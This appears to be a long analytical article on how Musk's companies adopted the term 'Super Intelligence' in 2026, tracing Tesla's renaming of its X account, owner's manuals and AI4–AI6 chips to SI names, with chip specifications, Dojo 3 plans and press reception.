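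But the timing suggests that Musk did not adopt "Super Intelligence" to attract investors, since the term would have been most useful before the share offering in June. SpaceX sold those shares as an AI company, and in July it gave the unit a new brand with "AI" in the name. Investors already knew "AI" and were paying for it. Musk also could not have been hoping to sell his own shares at a better price, because an agreement he signed before the offering bars him from selling any of his SpaceX shares until 2027.

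The name also probably had no effect on the stock price. Lange argues that a new label does not change revenue, margins or investment. The stock had risen almost 20% in the week to 6 October, but only the last two trading days of that week came after Musk's posts, and the White House meeting took place in the same week. Revenue in the renamed segment nearly tripled in the third quarter, and SpaceX attributed the increase over the previous year mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor and wider use of Grok.

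An interest in the share price may therefore have made the new name more attractive to Musk once Trump had introduced it, but it cannot explain why he waited until October. His interest in the government's goodwill may have had the same effect, and it would also explain the delay, because using "Super Intelligence" before 22 September would not have particularly pleased the president. That makes goodwill the more likely motive, though Musk could easily have had both, and he has acknowledged neither.

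### What the other signatories did

The five other executives who signed the accord had heard the same appeal from Trump, and their companies also had reasons to want his goodwill. None of the five is known to have renamed a company or product.

Lange reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began to call data centres "super intelligence factories" instead of "AI factories". TechSpot wrote that Zuckerberg had reportedly started using "super intelligence" for AI in general, but that Meta AI, his company's assistant, had kept its name. It is hard to tell whether his usage changed, because he already often talked about superintelligence in the older sense, and Meta had named its research division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, kept saying "AI" in public. According to Lange, the leading laboratories had not relabelled their models.

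These observations date from 5 and 6 October, barely a week after the order, and a large company might need longer to change a brand. But in December, Newsweek still gave Alexandr Wang's title at Meta as chief AI officer.

Musk's response was unusual, but the comparison is limited because the companies faced different choices. Google, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic do not have "AI" in their company names, so they could adopt Trump's term without renaming themselves. OpenAI does, and would have had to give up one of the best-known names in the industry. Musk's brand, which ended in the two letters Trump disliked, was only three months old, and he could change it with a reply to a stranger on X.

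## How the SI name reached Tesla's chips

Tesla started using "SI" without announcing it. The name appeared first on one of the company's X accounts, then in its owner's manuals, and by 6 November 2026 on slides about its chips. The manuals are the strongest evidence that Tesla adopted the term, because the company writes them itself. The only evidence for the chip names SI4, SI5 and SI6 is the slides, and it is unclear who presented them.

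### From TeslaAI to TeslaSI

By the morning of 9 October, Tesla had renamed its X account for AI work from TeslaAI to TeslaSI. In *TeslaAI change de nom*, an article on the French technology site Numerama, Imperatrice (2026) linked the change to the vocabulary Trump was promoting and to Musk's announcement about SpaceXAI a few days before. Musk had promised a new name only for SpaceXAI, but his "No more AI" could have applied to any of his companies.

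Trump's "enemy" post appeared only the day before Imperatrice's article, so Musk's posts, which were already several days old, are the likelier prompt.

An account name is easy to change and to change back, so TeslaSI was weak evidence that Tesla would rename any product. IT之家 describes a wider change, from "Tesla AI" to "Tesla Super Intelligence", or "Tesla SI" for short. This change may cover only the account, or also the engineering group whose work appears on it.

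### The owner's manuals

One sentence in the Model Y manual shows how Tesla's name for the car's computer changed during 2026. In March the sentence, in the driving-software chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, began "The Full Self-Driving computer installed in Model Y". By July Tesla had changed this to "The AI computer installed in Model Y", and in August the Model S manual used the same wording. On 28 October IT之家 quoted the Model Y sentence with "SI Computer" in place of "AI computer".

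IT之家's Chinese version of the rest of the sentence matches the July text almost phrase for phrase. In both, the computer takes the camera input, rapidly processes neural networks and makes decisions to guide the driver to the destination. IT之家 was therefore very likely quoting the real manual. The match also means that Tesla renamed the computer but kept the description of what it does.

According to IT之家, Tesla replaced "FSD Computer" with "SI Computer" in its manuals. The July and August wording suggests that the driving chapter used "AI computer" just before the change. Those two versions are from the English manual on Tesla's Chinese website, so the American edition may have changed at a different time. Both older names may also still have been in use, because Tesla had not finished its previous renaming. In April, Tesla's support page on upgrades used "AI computer" throughout its text,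 but owners had to select "Full Self-Driving computer" in the company's app to book an upgrade.

IT之家 found the new name in two other passages. In the chapter on climate control, Tesla excludes cars with "SI Computer 2.0 or 2.5" from certain functions, so the "Super Intelligence" label also covers computers much older than AI4. In the other passage, Tesla explains that owners can find out which computer they have by touching "Controls", then "Software", and looking for the "SI Computer" line, which used to read "AI Computer".

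IT之家 thought that the new name had probably not reached cars' screens yet and expected a software update to add it soon. If so, an owner who followed the new instruction before the update would have found "AI Computer" and had to guess that it was the same thing.

In the spring, Tesla told owners about the name "AI Computer" in the release notes for update 2026.2.9 before it changed the manual on its American site, which still had the older name in March. In the autumn, it changed the manual first and did not notify owners. IT之家 lists the Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck manuals but not those for the Model S and Model X, so the change may not have covered every model.

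### Where the chip presentation came from

Tom's Hardware made the chip names public on 6 November. Its article credits the picture to Tesla and says the company "disclosed" the roadmap. It reproduces a post by an X user who had expected AI4, AI5 and AI6 and was surprised that the chips had become SI4, SI5 and SI6 "in this latest presentation". The presentation therefore took place on or before 6 November.

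It is unclear who presented the roadmap, where, or on what day. Two other outlets covered it in detail, but neither names a speaker or an event, and both were retelling the Tom's Hardware article, so they don't independently confirm it. ServerNews wrote on 7 November that Tesla had presented the plans. A day later, 快科技's headline described the roadmap as "flowing out", which in Chinese usually implies a leak, but the article's first sentence says that Tesla disclosed it, and a later passage calls the slides "alleged".

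The slides list a 5-nanometre-class manufacturing process for SI4. 快科技 calls this a mistake and says that Samsung makes the chip on a 7-nanometre-class process. The discrepancy is some reason to doubt the slides, since the chip has been in Tesla's cars since 2023 and Tesla's engineers would know how Samsung makes it. But if the slides are genuine, Tesla's figure could be correct and the reporters' figure wrong, or Tesla could have made an error in its own presentation, as companies sometimes do.

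The new names fit the changes Tesla had already made to its account and manuals, but this doesn't prove that the slides are authentic. IT之家 had predicted on 28 October that AI5 and AI6 would become SI5 and SI6, so anyone who made up a roadmap the following week could have used the same names. The slides are still more likely to be Tesla's than not. Tom's Hardware, the outlet closest to the original, treats them as a disclosure, and none of the three reports mentions a denial from Tesla. If Tesla or Musk published the slides or publicly used the names SI5 and SI6, that would remove most of the remaining doubt.

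### Each generation's names

The table gives the successive names of Tesla's car computers and chips, with the Dojo 3 training chip at the end for comparison.

| Generation | Name before "AI" | Name with "AI" | Name with "SI" | Basis for the SI name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | HW2.0 | AI computer 2.0 | SI Computer 2.0 | Owner's manual; the short form "SI2.0" is only expected |
| 2.5 | HW2.5 | AI computer 2.5 | SI Computer 2.5 | Owner's manual; the short form "SI2.5" is only expected |
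| 3 | HW3 | None in regular use | SI3 | Only expected, by IT之家 |
| 4 | HW4 | AI4 | SI4 | Roadmap slides |
| 4.5 | HW4.5 | AI4.5 | None known | None |
| 5 | HW5 | AI5 | SI5 | Roadmap slides |
| 6 | None known | AI6 | SI6 | Roadmap slides |
| Dojo 3 | Dojo 3 (D3) | None | None | Kept its name |

"SI Computer" is the name of the whole line of computers, while "SI4" refers to one generation, so the manual can mention an "SI Computer 2.0" even though Tesla is not known to have used "SI2.0". Tesla could easily drop the word "Computer", but so far the shorter form is IT之家's guess.

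The name "SI3" is less certain. Tesla kept the name HW3 when it renamed HW4 in 2024, so there was no official "AI3" to convert. If Tesla keeps the HW3 name again, owners of these cars will have an "SI Computer" that contains HW3 chips.

The name "AI4.5" probably refers to two products, a revised computer and a new chip that Tesla reportedly cancelled. Electrek's *Tesla quietly starts shipping Model Y with new AI4.5 computer* (2026) reports that people who took delivery of Model Ys from Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, in late December and January found computers labelled "AP4.5" or "AP45". The computers matched a part number in Tesla's catalogue, but Tesla announced nothing. In December 2026, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had abandoned a planned chip "called AI4.5", citing two people familiar with the matter. Customers had been driving cars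 with the revised computer for most of a year by then, so it is unlikely to be the planned chip. The roadmap, as 快科技 describes it, goes straight from SI4 to SI5.

Some lists also include SI7, SI8 and SI9. Musk has said that Tesla plans chips called AI7, AI8 and AI9, and ServerNews added the SI versions in brackets, extending the pattern on its own.

Dojo 3 probably kept its name because the name never contained "AI". Every change Tesla is known to have made replaced only those two letters: TeslaAI became TeslaSI, "AI Computer" became "SI Computer", and AI4 became SI4. "Full Self-Driving" also had no "AI" to replace. This pattern suggests that Tesla was replacing a term rather than judging which products are most intelligent.

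### What stayed the same in the cars

The renaming did not change the chips customers already had. Tesla can't alter a chip's circuits after Samsung has made it, and editing an online manual does not change the software. If a car drove differently in November than in September, an update to its driving software would be the reason. Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to cars with AI4 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw Computing Power*.

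The name change did not affect what the cars were allowed to do. In October, customers still had to supervise their cars. On Tesla's third-quarter results call on 21 October, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, said he expected unsupervised driving "somewhere around Q2 next year".

Owners of HW3 cars have the most reason to care whether a new name means new hardware. Tesla has acknowledged that HW3 can't support unsupervised driving, and IT之家 reports that Tesla plans to offer an upgrade. Shareholders voted on questions for Tesla's October earnings call, and the fifth most popular, backed by 652,900 shares, asked when HW3 owners would know whether they could get new hardware for free. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla passed over this question and answered questions that ranked lower. A week later the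 press noticed "SI Computer" in the manuals. If that name appears on an HW3 owner's screen, the car will have the same computer and will still need new hardware for the unsupervised driving that Tesla sold.

### No reason from Tesla

Tesla has not explained the change. IT之家 suggested that Musk seemed to be following the US government. Tom's Hardware likewise attributed the chip names to the same cause as the SpaceXSI name. Both explanations are reasonable given the order of events.

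Tesla gave no reason for the name "AI Computer" either. EVXL suggested at the time that a broader name than "FSD Computer" made sense because Tesla wanted to use the hardware for more than driving. Musk had talked, for example, about linking parked cars into a large shared computer.

That argument doesn't work for "SI Computer". The new name covers no task that "AI Computer" left out, and no report links the October change to a new use for the hardware. With no known practical reason for the change, the example of Trump and Musk remains the best explanation for Tesla's choice.

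### Old and new names since November

Tesla has not used the new term consistently. SpaceX put "Super Intelligence" into a securities filing in October, but no report describes a similar change in Tesla's filings. It is unclear whether executives said "AI5" or "SI5" on the October earnings call, and Lambert reports that no one mentioned HW3, "AI3" or a retrofit. He calls Elluswamy Tesla's "head of AI", but that may not be Tesla's own name for the job.

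The Information's article is also weak evidence of how people inside Tesla talk. Its two sources may have said "AI4.5", but the project probably got that name well before October, and a reporter would have chosen the name readers knew anyway.

On 22 November, Musk called the current car chip "AI4" in a reply on X. EconoTimes also uses that name in its account of his remarks that day, and it calls the next chip, which will go first to Optimus robots and training clusters, AI5. The account paraphrases Musk, so the name AI5 could be the reporter's.

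Musk used "AI4" more than two weeks after the slides with "SI4" became public, and about a month after the manuals changed. A Chinese report of 6 December on Tesla's shareholder meeting also quotes him talking about AI4. By then, the staff who look after Tesla's X account and manuals had followed "No more AI" more closely than Musk had.

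## What the renamed chips do and how they fit Musk's superintelligence plans

SI4, the only renamed chip in regular production, is used to drive cars and has little to do with superintelligence. SI5 is due in 2027 and will go first to Optimus robots and Tesla's training clusters. SI6 should follow around 2029 or 2030. The chip closest to Musk's superintelligence plans is Dojo 3, which does not have "SI" in its name. It is a training chip that Musk has linked to computing in orbit.

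### The four chips on the roadmap

The table combines the November roadmap, as 快科技 describes it, with statements by Musk from the autumn.

| Chip | Main use | Manufacturer and process | Memory | Power | Claimed performance against SI4 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI4 | Driving Tesla's current cars | Samsung, 7 nm class (5 nm on the slides) | About 16 GB (estimate) | Not published | 1 | Since 2023 |
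| SI5 | Optimus and training clusters, later perhaps cars | TSMC, 3 nm class; Samsung, 2 nm class | 72 or 96 GB | 250–800 W | 40 times | Second quarter of 2027 |
| SI6 | Optimus and data centres | Samsung, 2 nm class | 144 GB | Not published | 80 times | 2029–2030 |
| Dojo 3 | Training, probably in orbit | Not published | Stacked memory, amount not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

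The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology, not measurements of any part of the chip. A lower number generally means more transistors fit in the same area and each uses less energy.

SI4 has a conventional package, while SI5 and SI6 are multi-chip modules, which hold several pieces of silicon in one package. Small pieces are cheaper to make than one large piece because a speck of dust on the wafer ruins less silicon.

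TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas will both make SI5. Outlook Business' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Confirms AI5 Chip Design Nears Completion* explains that Tesla wants both companies to make it to get enough chips for its cars and data centres. The two companies' manufacturing processes differ, so Tesla's engineers had to prepare a separate physical layout for each factory. The chip reached tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory, in April 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, reported in July that the Samsung version had also taped out, months after TSMC's.

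The reports differ on SI5's memory. On 3 October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), a Hungarian news item, said that Musk had cut it to 72 gigabytes and that AI6 would probably have 144. The roadmap gives SI5 six times SI4's memory, or 96 gigabytes if SI4 has 16. That part of the slides may predate Musk's cut. For SI6, 快科技 gives both eight and nine times SI4's memory. Nine times 16 is 144, which matches Musk's October figure, so "eight" is probably a mistake.

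SI5's wide power range reflects its different uses. The Optimus prototype Tesla showed in 2022 had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. A 250-watt chip would drain it in about nine hours even if the robot never moved, and an 800-watt chip in less than three. The upper end therefore makes sense only for a machine with a permanent power supply, such as a server.

### The arithmetic behind "40 times" and "80 times"

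Tom's Hardware multiplies HW3's 72 TOPS by three to eight, the range Musk gave, to estimate 216 to 576 TOPS for SI4. It then multiplies that range by 40 to get 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS for SI5, and by 80 to get 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS for SI6. Both foreign retellings repeat this calculation. Only the 72 TOPS figure is an official speed. The multiples are Musk's or Tesla's claims, and nobody outside the company has measured an SI5 or SI6.

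The 72 TOPS rating is for one chip. The HW3 computer contains two, and IT之家 rates it at 144 TOPS. The same report gives AI4 about 500 TOPS and 32 gigabytes of memory, which must also be the totals for two chips. One SI4 chip would then deliver about 250 TOPS, roughly three and a half times as much as an HW3 chip. This is near the bottom of the range that Tom's Hardware used, so the upper estimates for SI5 and SI6 are probably much too high.

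A bigger problem is that TOPS measures only part of the 40-fold gain Musk claimed. He reached that figure by multiplying an eightfold increase in computing power, which TOPS does measure, by a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon. Suppose SI4 needs ten simple operations to work out a function that neural networks use often, and SI5 has a circuit that does it in two. SI5 would finish that step five times as fast at the same TOPS rating, because it would have less work to do. Multiplying the TOPS figure by five as well would count operations the chip never performs.

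Musk's later figures again imply a factor of up to five between the gains in overall performance and in raw computing power. According to EconoTimes, he said in November that AI5 would have about ten times AI4's raw computing power and up to 50 times its overall performance. He added that the gains would vary by task, so the factor of five is a best case and some software will gain much less.

Without that factor, SI5's speed is 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, which is eight to ten times 250. HardverFokusz.hu gives the same range. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that AI5 had five times the computing power of two AI4 chips, which would be 2,500 TOPS. Most of these numbers probably come from Musk, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems, but it does show that his claims are consistent once raw speed is separated from optimisation.

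HardverFokusz.hu also compares one AI5 with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2022. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2,000 TOPS for eight-bit arithmetic without the speedup from skipping zeros, so AI5's figures are probably for eight-bit arithmetic too.

| Chip | Estimate by Tom's Hardware (TOPS) | Raw speed if SI4 has 250 TOPS |
|---|---|---|
| SI4 | 216–576 | About 250 |
| SI5 | 8,640–23,040 | 2,000–2,500 |
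| SI6 | 17,280–46,080 | 4,000–5,000, or 20,000 |

The last column gives two possible values for SI6 because it is unclear what "80 times" means. The figure is twice the 40 for SI5, so it may include the same gain from optimisation. If so, SI6 would have twice SI5's raw speed, or 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS. If Tesla meant 80 times the raw computing power, SI6 would reach 20,000 TOPS.

### Why the comparison with Rubin is loose

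Tom's Hardware estimates SI6's speed at up to 46,080 TOPS, compared with 50,000 for Nvidia's Rubin. The two figures may not be comparable, because Rubin's is for four-bit numbers and Tesla has not said which format SI6's is for. Rubin reaches 17,500 TOPS in eight-bit arithmetic. If SI6's figure is also for eight bits, the chip could be anywhere from less than a third as fast as Rubin to slightly faster, depending on what "80 times" means.

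SI6 is also three or four years away, whereas Nvidia was already shipping Rubin in November 2026. Nvidia will have newer processors by the time SI6 arrives.

TOPS also doesn't measure memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. Rubin uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. 快科技 doesn't expect HBM in SI6 because of its cost, and estimates SI5's bandwidth at 768 to 1,536 gigabytes per second, depending on the type of memory. That estimate is uncertain because 快科技 assumes graphics memory, whereas HardverFokusz.hu reports that AI5 will have LPDDR5, a low-power type common in phones.

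Memory bandwidth matters most when a chip runs a large language model for a single user. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip must read most of the parameters it uses from memory, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle until they arrive. A chip with a high TOPS rating but slow memory can be a poor choice for such a model even if it processes video very well.

### The AI4.5 car chip

Memory bandwidth also seems to have led Tesla to cancel AI4.5, its planned next chip upgrade for its cars. On the first-quarter earnings call of 22 April 2026, Musk announced that Tesla would raise the memory of each AI4 chip from 16 to 32 gigabytes and its computing power and bandwidth by about 10%. Production was to begin in mid-2027, according to *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* (刘, 2026).

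On 22 November Musk said that Tesla had cut the memory to 24 gigabytes. He explained that memory was "super expensive" and that it was "hard to use 32GB anyway, given memory bandwidth constraints" (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*). A car's computer that had to read 32 gigabytes once for each of 36 images a second would need a bandwidth of 1,152 gigabytes per second. A real driving network does not read its whole memory for every image, but the example shows why extra memory is of limited use if the chip can't read it in time.

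On 2 December, The Information reported that Musk had abandoned AI4.5. According to Faisal's account of the report, Tesla had tried to save energy by switching the chip to a faster version of the low-power memory used in phones, but the chip then could not move data quickly enough. Tesla has not confirmed the cancellation, but the report fits the bandwidth problem Musk had described publicly.

Tesla has run into this limit before. According to 刘, Musk said in April that HW3 could not run unsupervised FSD because it had only an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth. The problem would not have been clear from TOPS alone, since an AI4 chip is only about three and a half times as fast as HW3 by that measure.

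Without AI4.5, Tesla has no new chip designed mainly for cars. It is now considering using AI5 and AI6, which it designed chiefly for Optimus and data centres. 凤凰网's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) notes that cars have stricter safety requirements, so either chip might need extra safeguards. Both also use enough power to shorten a car's range. An electric car that uses 150 watt-hours per kilometre draws about 4.5 kilowatts at a city speed of 30 kilometres an hour, and one 800-watt chip would add almost 18%. Tesla is therefore looking at simpler versions that use less power.

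Musk gave a partial answer at the shareholder meeting the day after the report. He said that cars would move gradually to AI5 in a few years because AI4's manufacturing process is getting old, and that AI6 and AI7 might follow. This modifies his reply of 22 November, which gave no end date for AI4 in cars.

He also argued that AI4 could still improve. According to IT之家, he said FSD now ran about ten times as efficiently on AI4 as at the start of 2025, and version 15 had about ten times as many parameters as version 14. He credited training, since a network with more training can do the same job with less computing in the car. He was "very confident" that AI4 could become ten times as safe as a human driver, and thought it might eventually be a hundred times as safe.

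### What Musk has forecast about superintelligence

Musk's forecasts about superintelligence concern AI in general more than Tesla's chips. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be by 2027 at the latest. He expected it to be smarter than all humans combined in about 2030 or 2031.

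In less than two years, Musk had pushed both dates back by one or two years. The earlier of his new deadlines had not quite passed by early December 2026, and it may be hard to agree on whether AI has met it, because Musk did not propose a test and a system can be better than every mathematician at proofs but worse than an ordinary office worker at organising a month's work. "Smarter than any human" in every field would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, while "smarter than all humans combined" goes well beyond it.

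Musk made superintelligence part of Tesla's plans at the shareholder meeting on 3 December. 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) reports that he called the combination of superintelligence and humanoid robots the only path he could foresee to a good future. He said it could bring "universal high income", his term for a world in which machines produce so much that everyone can live well. Tesla's stated mission is now to build a world of "amazing abundance", and Musk expects Optimus to bring in about 80% of the company's revenue in the long run.

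In this plan, the superintelligence does the thinking and the robots do the physical work. Tesla supplies the robots, but it may not supply the superintelligence. Most of what Musk has said suggests that the superintelligence will come from the company that makes Grok, a chatbot owned by SpaceX. In October 2025, he put the probability that Grok 5, a planned version, would achieve AGI at 10% and rising.

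Musk told shareholders that Tesla had about ten times as much computing power for training as all other carmakers combined, and that training was one of its largest expenses. He also mentioned an "Optimus Academy", in which robots start with data from people and then practise in simulation and in the real world. A robot that could learn any household or factory job would be far more general than a driving system, but that alone would not make it superintelligent.

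The division between Tesla and SpaceX may not last. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said talks with SpaceX were progressing but had not produced an agreement. If they merged, one company would own Grok, Optimus and the SI chips, and "Super Intelligence" would be easier to defend as a name for chips that served both Grok and Optimus.

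### How reliable Tesla's chip dates have been

Musk's plans depend on chips that Tesla has not yet made in quantity, and his record on chip dates is poor. In January, Electrek (2026) pointed out that he had called AI5's design "almost done" after calling it "finished" in July 2025. The chip taped out in April 2026, so the January statement was roughly right and the 2025 one was premature. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026), Musk said the team worked on the design every weekend for six months, including holidays.

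Since then the date for volume production has been steadier. In January Electrek expected it in mid-2027, and at the December meeting Musk still named the second quarter of 2027. But AI5's purpose changed. In January, Musk posted that it would make Tesla's cars almost perfect and greatly improve Optimus. By the April earnings call, AI5 was no longer a "pressing issue" for cars.

The target of a new chip every 12 months looks unrealistic, because the roadmap places SI6 two to three years after SI5. Musk repeated the target when he announced that AI5 was nearly finished and that work on AI6 had begun.

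Dojo, Tesla's project for building its own training computers, has an even worse record. In the summer of 2025 Musk expected its second cluster to be operating "at scale" in 2026. Within weeks he disbanded the team, according to BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*. In January 2026 he announced that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3, so the chip on the November slides comes from a project revived less than a year after it was closed. Tesla had lost some of its Dojo expertise by then. Ganesh Venkataramanan, a former head of Dojo, had co-founded DensityAI with two other former Tesla engineers, according to eWeek's *Tesla Ends Dojo Supercomputer, Focuses on Next-Gen AI Chips*.

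### Dojo 3 and computing in orbit

Dojo 3 is designed differently from the first Dojo. ServerNews describes the older system as 25 D1 processors joined into one unit with 11 gigabytes of SRAM, memory built into the chip. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so only a small amount fits on a chip. Dojo 3 will combine chiplets, small pieces of silicon that together act as one processor, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

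HBM is slower than SRAM but holds far more data, and training takes more memory than inference. During inference, a chip stores the network's parameters and its current working values. During training, it also stores the intermediate results of each step and a running record of past adjustments to each parameter. The total can be several times the size of the network. With HBM, Tesla would be using the same approach to memory as Nvidia, which suggests that the first Dojo's reliance on SRAM was a mistake for large models.

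Tesla has not announced Dojo 3's speed, memory size, manufacturer or date. According to ServerNews, the company says only that it is optimising the system for "space", training and scalability. The Russian report translates "space" as the room the system takes up, but adds that the chip also appears to be meant for outer space. The Tom's Hardware headline has Dojo 3 "headed to space". Outer space is the more likely meaning, since Musk wrote in January that AI7 and Dojo 3 would be for AI computing in space. Basenor's *Tesla Dojo 3 Chip Discussions Begin*, a post on a car-accessory seller's blog, gives the same purpose.

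Musk wants to put computers in orbit because they need so much electricity. A satellite in a suitable orbit gets sunlight almost all the time, and its owner doesn't have to buy land or wait for a connection to the power grid. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, that is, by early 2029. SpaceX had just asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

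Chips are difficult to engineer for space. Charged particles from the Sun and deep space can change stored bits or damage circuits, so ServerNews expects at least some versions of Dojo 3 to be resistant to radiation. Cooling is also harder, because there is no air to carry heat away and a satellite can lose it only by radiating it. A panel at about 27 °C radiates roughly 460 watts per square metre from each side. One 800-watt chip would need nearly a square metre of panel radiating from both sides, and a thousand such chips would need a panel bigger than three tennis courts.

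Smith, on the site AIgazine, says that AI7 and Dojo 3 should together add more than 10 gigawatts of computing a year, and AI8 and Dojo 3 more than 100. At 800 watts a chip, 100 gigawatts would take 125 million chips a year, not counting the power for memory, networks and cooling. By contrast, Electrek reports that Tesla will have to wait until mid-2027 for the "several hundred thousand" AI5 chips it would need to start using them in cars.

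Tesla would need new factories to approach that. Terafab, a chipmaking venture of Tesla and SpaceX, is supposed to start volume production in the second half of 2028, and Faisal reports that Tesla is talking to Intel about backup manufacturing. Samsung will make SI6 under an agreement that runs until 2033, and the November roadmap does not assign that chip to Terafab.

### How well "Super Intelligence" fits each chip

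SI4, formerly AI4, fits its new name least well. It runs a driving network with fixed parameters, and Musk's highest ambition for it is very safe driving. Tesla has also used AI4 computers alongside Nvidia's processors in a training cluster, but this was a secondary use of hardware made for cars.

SI5 fits Musk's superintelligence plans better. It will go first into robots and training clusters, so it will do a broader range of work and help train new models. But those models will be Tesla's own, for driving and for Optimus, and there is no announced plan to train Grok on SI5. SI6 has a similar role, with more emphasis on data centres.

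The case for giving the whole chip family one ambitious name depends on Musk's idea, in a remark quoted by Shilov, that Tesla should use "basically the same chip" everywhere. He wanted two in a car or robot and many more on a server board. The larger number is garbled in the transcript but was probably 512. A board with 512 SI6 chips would have about 74 terabytes of memory, enough for about 74 trillion eight-bit parameters. In principle, the same chip could control a robot's hand and run an extremely large general model.

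Musk defended this plan when he closed Dojo in August 2025. He said that it made no sense to develop two very different chips, and that AI5, AI6 and their successors would be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training", according to eWeek. Putting many chips on one board would also greatly reduce the cost and complexity of the cables between them. Inference hardware would be important for a superintelligence too, if one were built, because it would be needed for as long as anyone used the system, while the training hardware could be reused for the next model.

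However, Tesla has since gone back to two kinds of chip. In August 2025 Musk said that Dojo 3 "arguably lives on" as a large number of AI6 chips on a single board, BusinessGhana reports. Under that plan, SI6 would be Tesla's training chip as well as its robot chip, and the name would have a reasonable technical basis. But the November roadmap shows Dojo 3 as a separate product with its own design and type of memory. Tesla uses the "SI" name for the other kind of chip, which is only "pretty good" at training.

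This case is also weak because it depends on future products. What SI6 might do in 2030 is no reason to rename a chip from 2023, or to call even older hardware "SI Computer 2.0". The designs also did not change in the autumn of 2026 in a way that called for a new name. AI5's design was finished in April and its main job was decided by then, yet Tesla kept calling it AI5 until after the September order.

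## How the press received the SI names, and whether they mislead

Journalists wrote much more about "Super Intelligence" as a government term and a SpaceX brand than about Tesla's chip names. Most of the criticism came in September and October 2026, before the chip names were public. The main criticism also applies to Tesla, because a driving computer is not superintelligent in any established sense. But "SI Computer" is unlikely to cause the kind of trouble Tesla had with "Full Self-Driving", which could mislead drivers about whether they had to watch the road.

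### What each kind of outlet covered

| Outlet | Article by | Date (2026) | What the article is about | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalopnik | Frank | 5 October | SpaceXAI | Trump's influence |
| 24/7 Wall St. | Lange | 6 October | SpaceXAI | What shareholders should ask |
| TechRadar | Eric Hal Schwartz | 7 October | SpaceXAI and the federal term | Government policy on AI |
| Numerama | Imperatrice | 9 October | Tesla's X account | The spread of Trump's term |
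| IT之家 | Staff | 28 October | Tesla's car computer | The owner's manuals |
| Tom's Hardware | Anton Shilov | 6 November | Tesla's chips | Specifications |
| ServerNews | Vladimir Mironenko | 7 November | Tesla's chips | Specifications |
| 快科技 | Staff | 8 November | Tesla's chips | Specifications |

Only the last three articles are mainly about the chips, and the second and third of these retell the first. The hardware press covered the names only briefly. Shilov put the "SI" branding in his headline and explained it early in the article, then moved on to speed, memory and manufacturing. Mironenko wrote that Tesla had changed the names because it now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which only restates the change. This brevity is unsurprising, since readers of these sites want to know how fast a chip is and when it will arrive.

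The hardware reporters also kept "AI" as the general word. Shilov's headline calls the products "AI accelerators" before mentioning their new "SI" branding, and Mironenko's headline does the same in Russian. They treated "SI" as part of Tesla's product names, not as a term for other companies' chips.

Car and general technology sites were more interested in Trump, and some made fun of the name. Frank wrote that "SpaceXSI" "rolls off the tongue like Lake Amerigo Vespucci". The joke is apparently about Trump's effort to rename Lake Ontario. Schwartz (2026) lists that effort among the president's earlier renamings in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, a round-up in The Week. TechRadar's opinion piece mocked the government, accusing it of passing off a change of terminology as a technological strategy.

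Numerama's article is the only one in this group about Tesla. In it, Imperatrice presented the new name of Tesla's X account as a sign that Trump's term was spreading among private companies. Her evidence was weak, because Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX.

Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, had better evidence about the rest of the industry. None of the AI companies' representatives would discuss the name on the record, but some told him privately that their companies generally supported it and planned to use "SI" when they met the president or worked with the federal government. Others did not expect it to catch on outside those settings. One source compared it to "Gulf of America", which many oil executives adopted. On this evidence, most companies saw the term as a courtesy to Trump. Tesla went further by putting it in drivers' manuals.

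In the financial press, Lange told SpaceX's shareholders to ask why the company was changing the name again. He pointed to the second-quarter accounts, in which the AI division took in $2.56 billion and SpaceX spent $15.83 billion on AI computing. The question matters less for Tesla's shareholders, because Tesla uses its chips in its own products and has not renamed any part of its accounts.

### Mistakes in the coverage

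According to the summary of Frank's article, Trump "requested tech companies to rebrand" AI. No public request of this kind is known from before the article appeared on 5 October, and the September order did not cover companies. Lawler reports that after the White House meeting on 29 September, Trump said, "Now we're calling it, again, super." The executives were beside him, so "we" may have included them, but he was announcing the name rather than asking companies to use it. He could have asked them in private. His first public attack on everyone who still said "artificial intelligence" came on 8 October, three days after the article.

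Some reporters treated Musk's promise as a completed change. On 28 October, IT之家 wrote that he had renamed SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI earlier that month, although SpaceX had by then confirmed only the new name of a division in its accounts. Lange was more careful and wrote that nothing was official yet. He correctly counted SpaceXSI as the unit's third name since February, but the summary under his headline gives it as the fourth.

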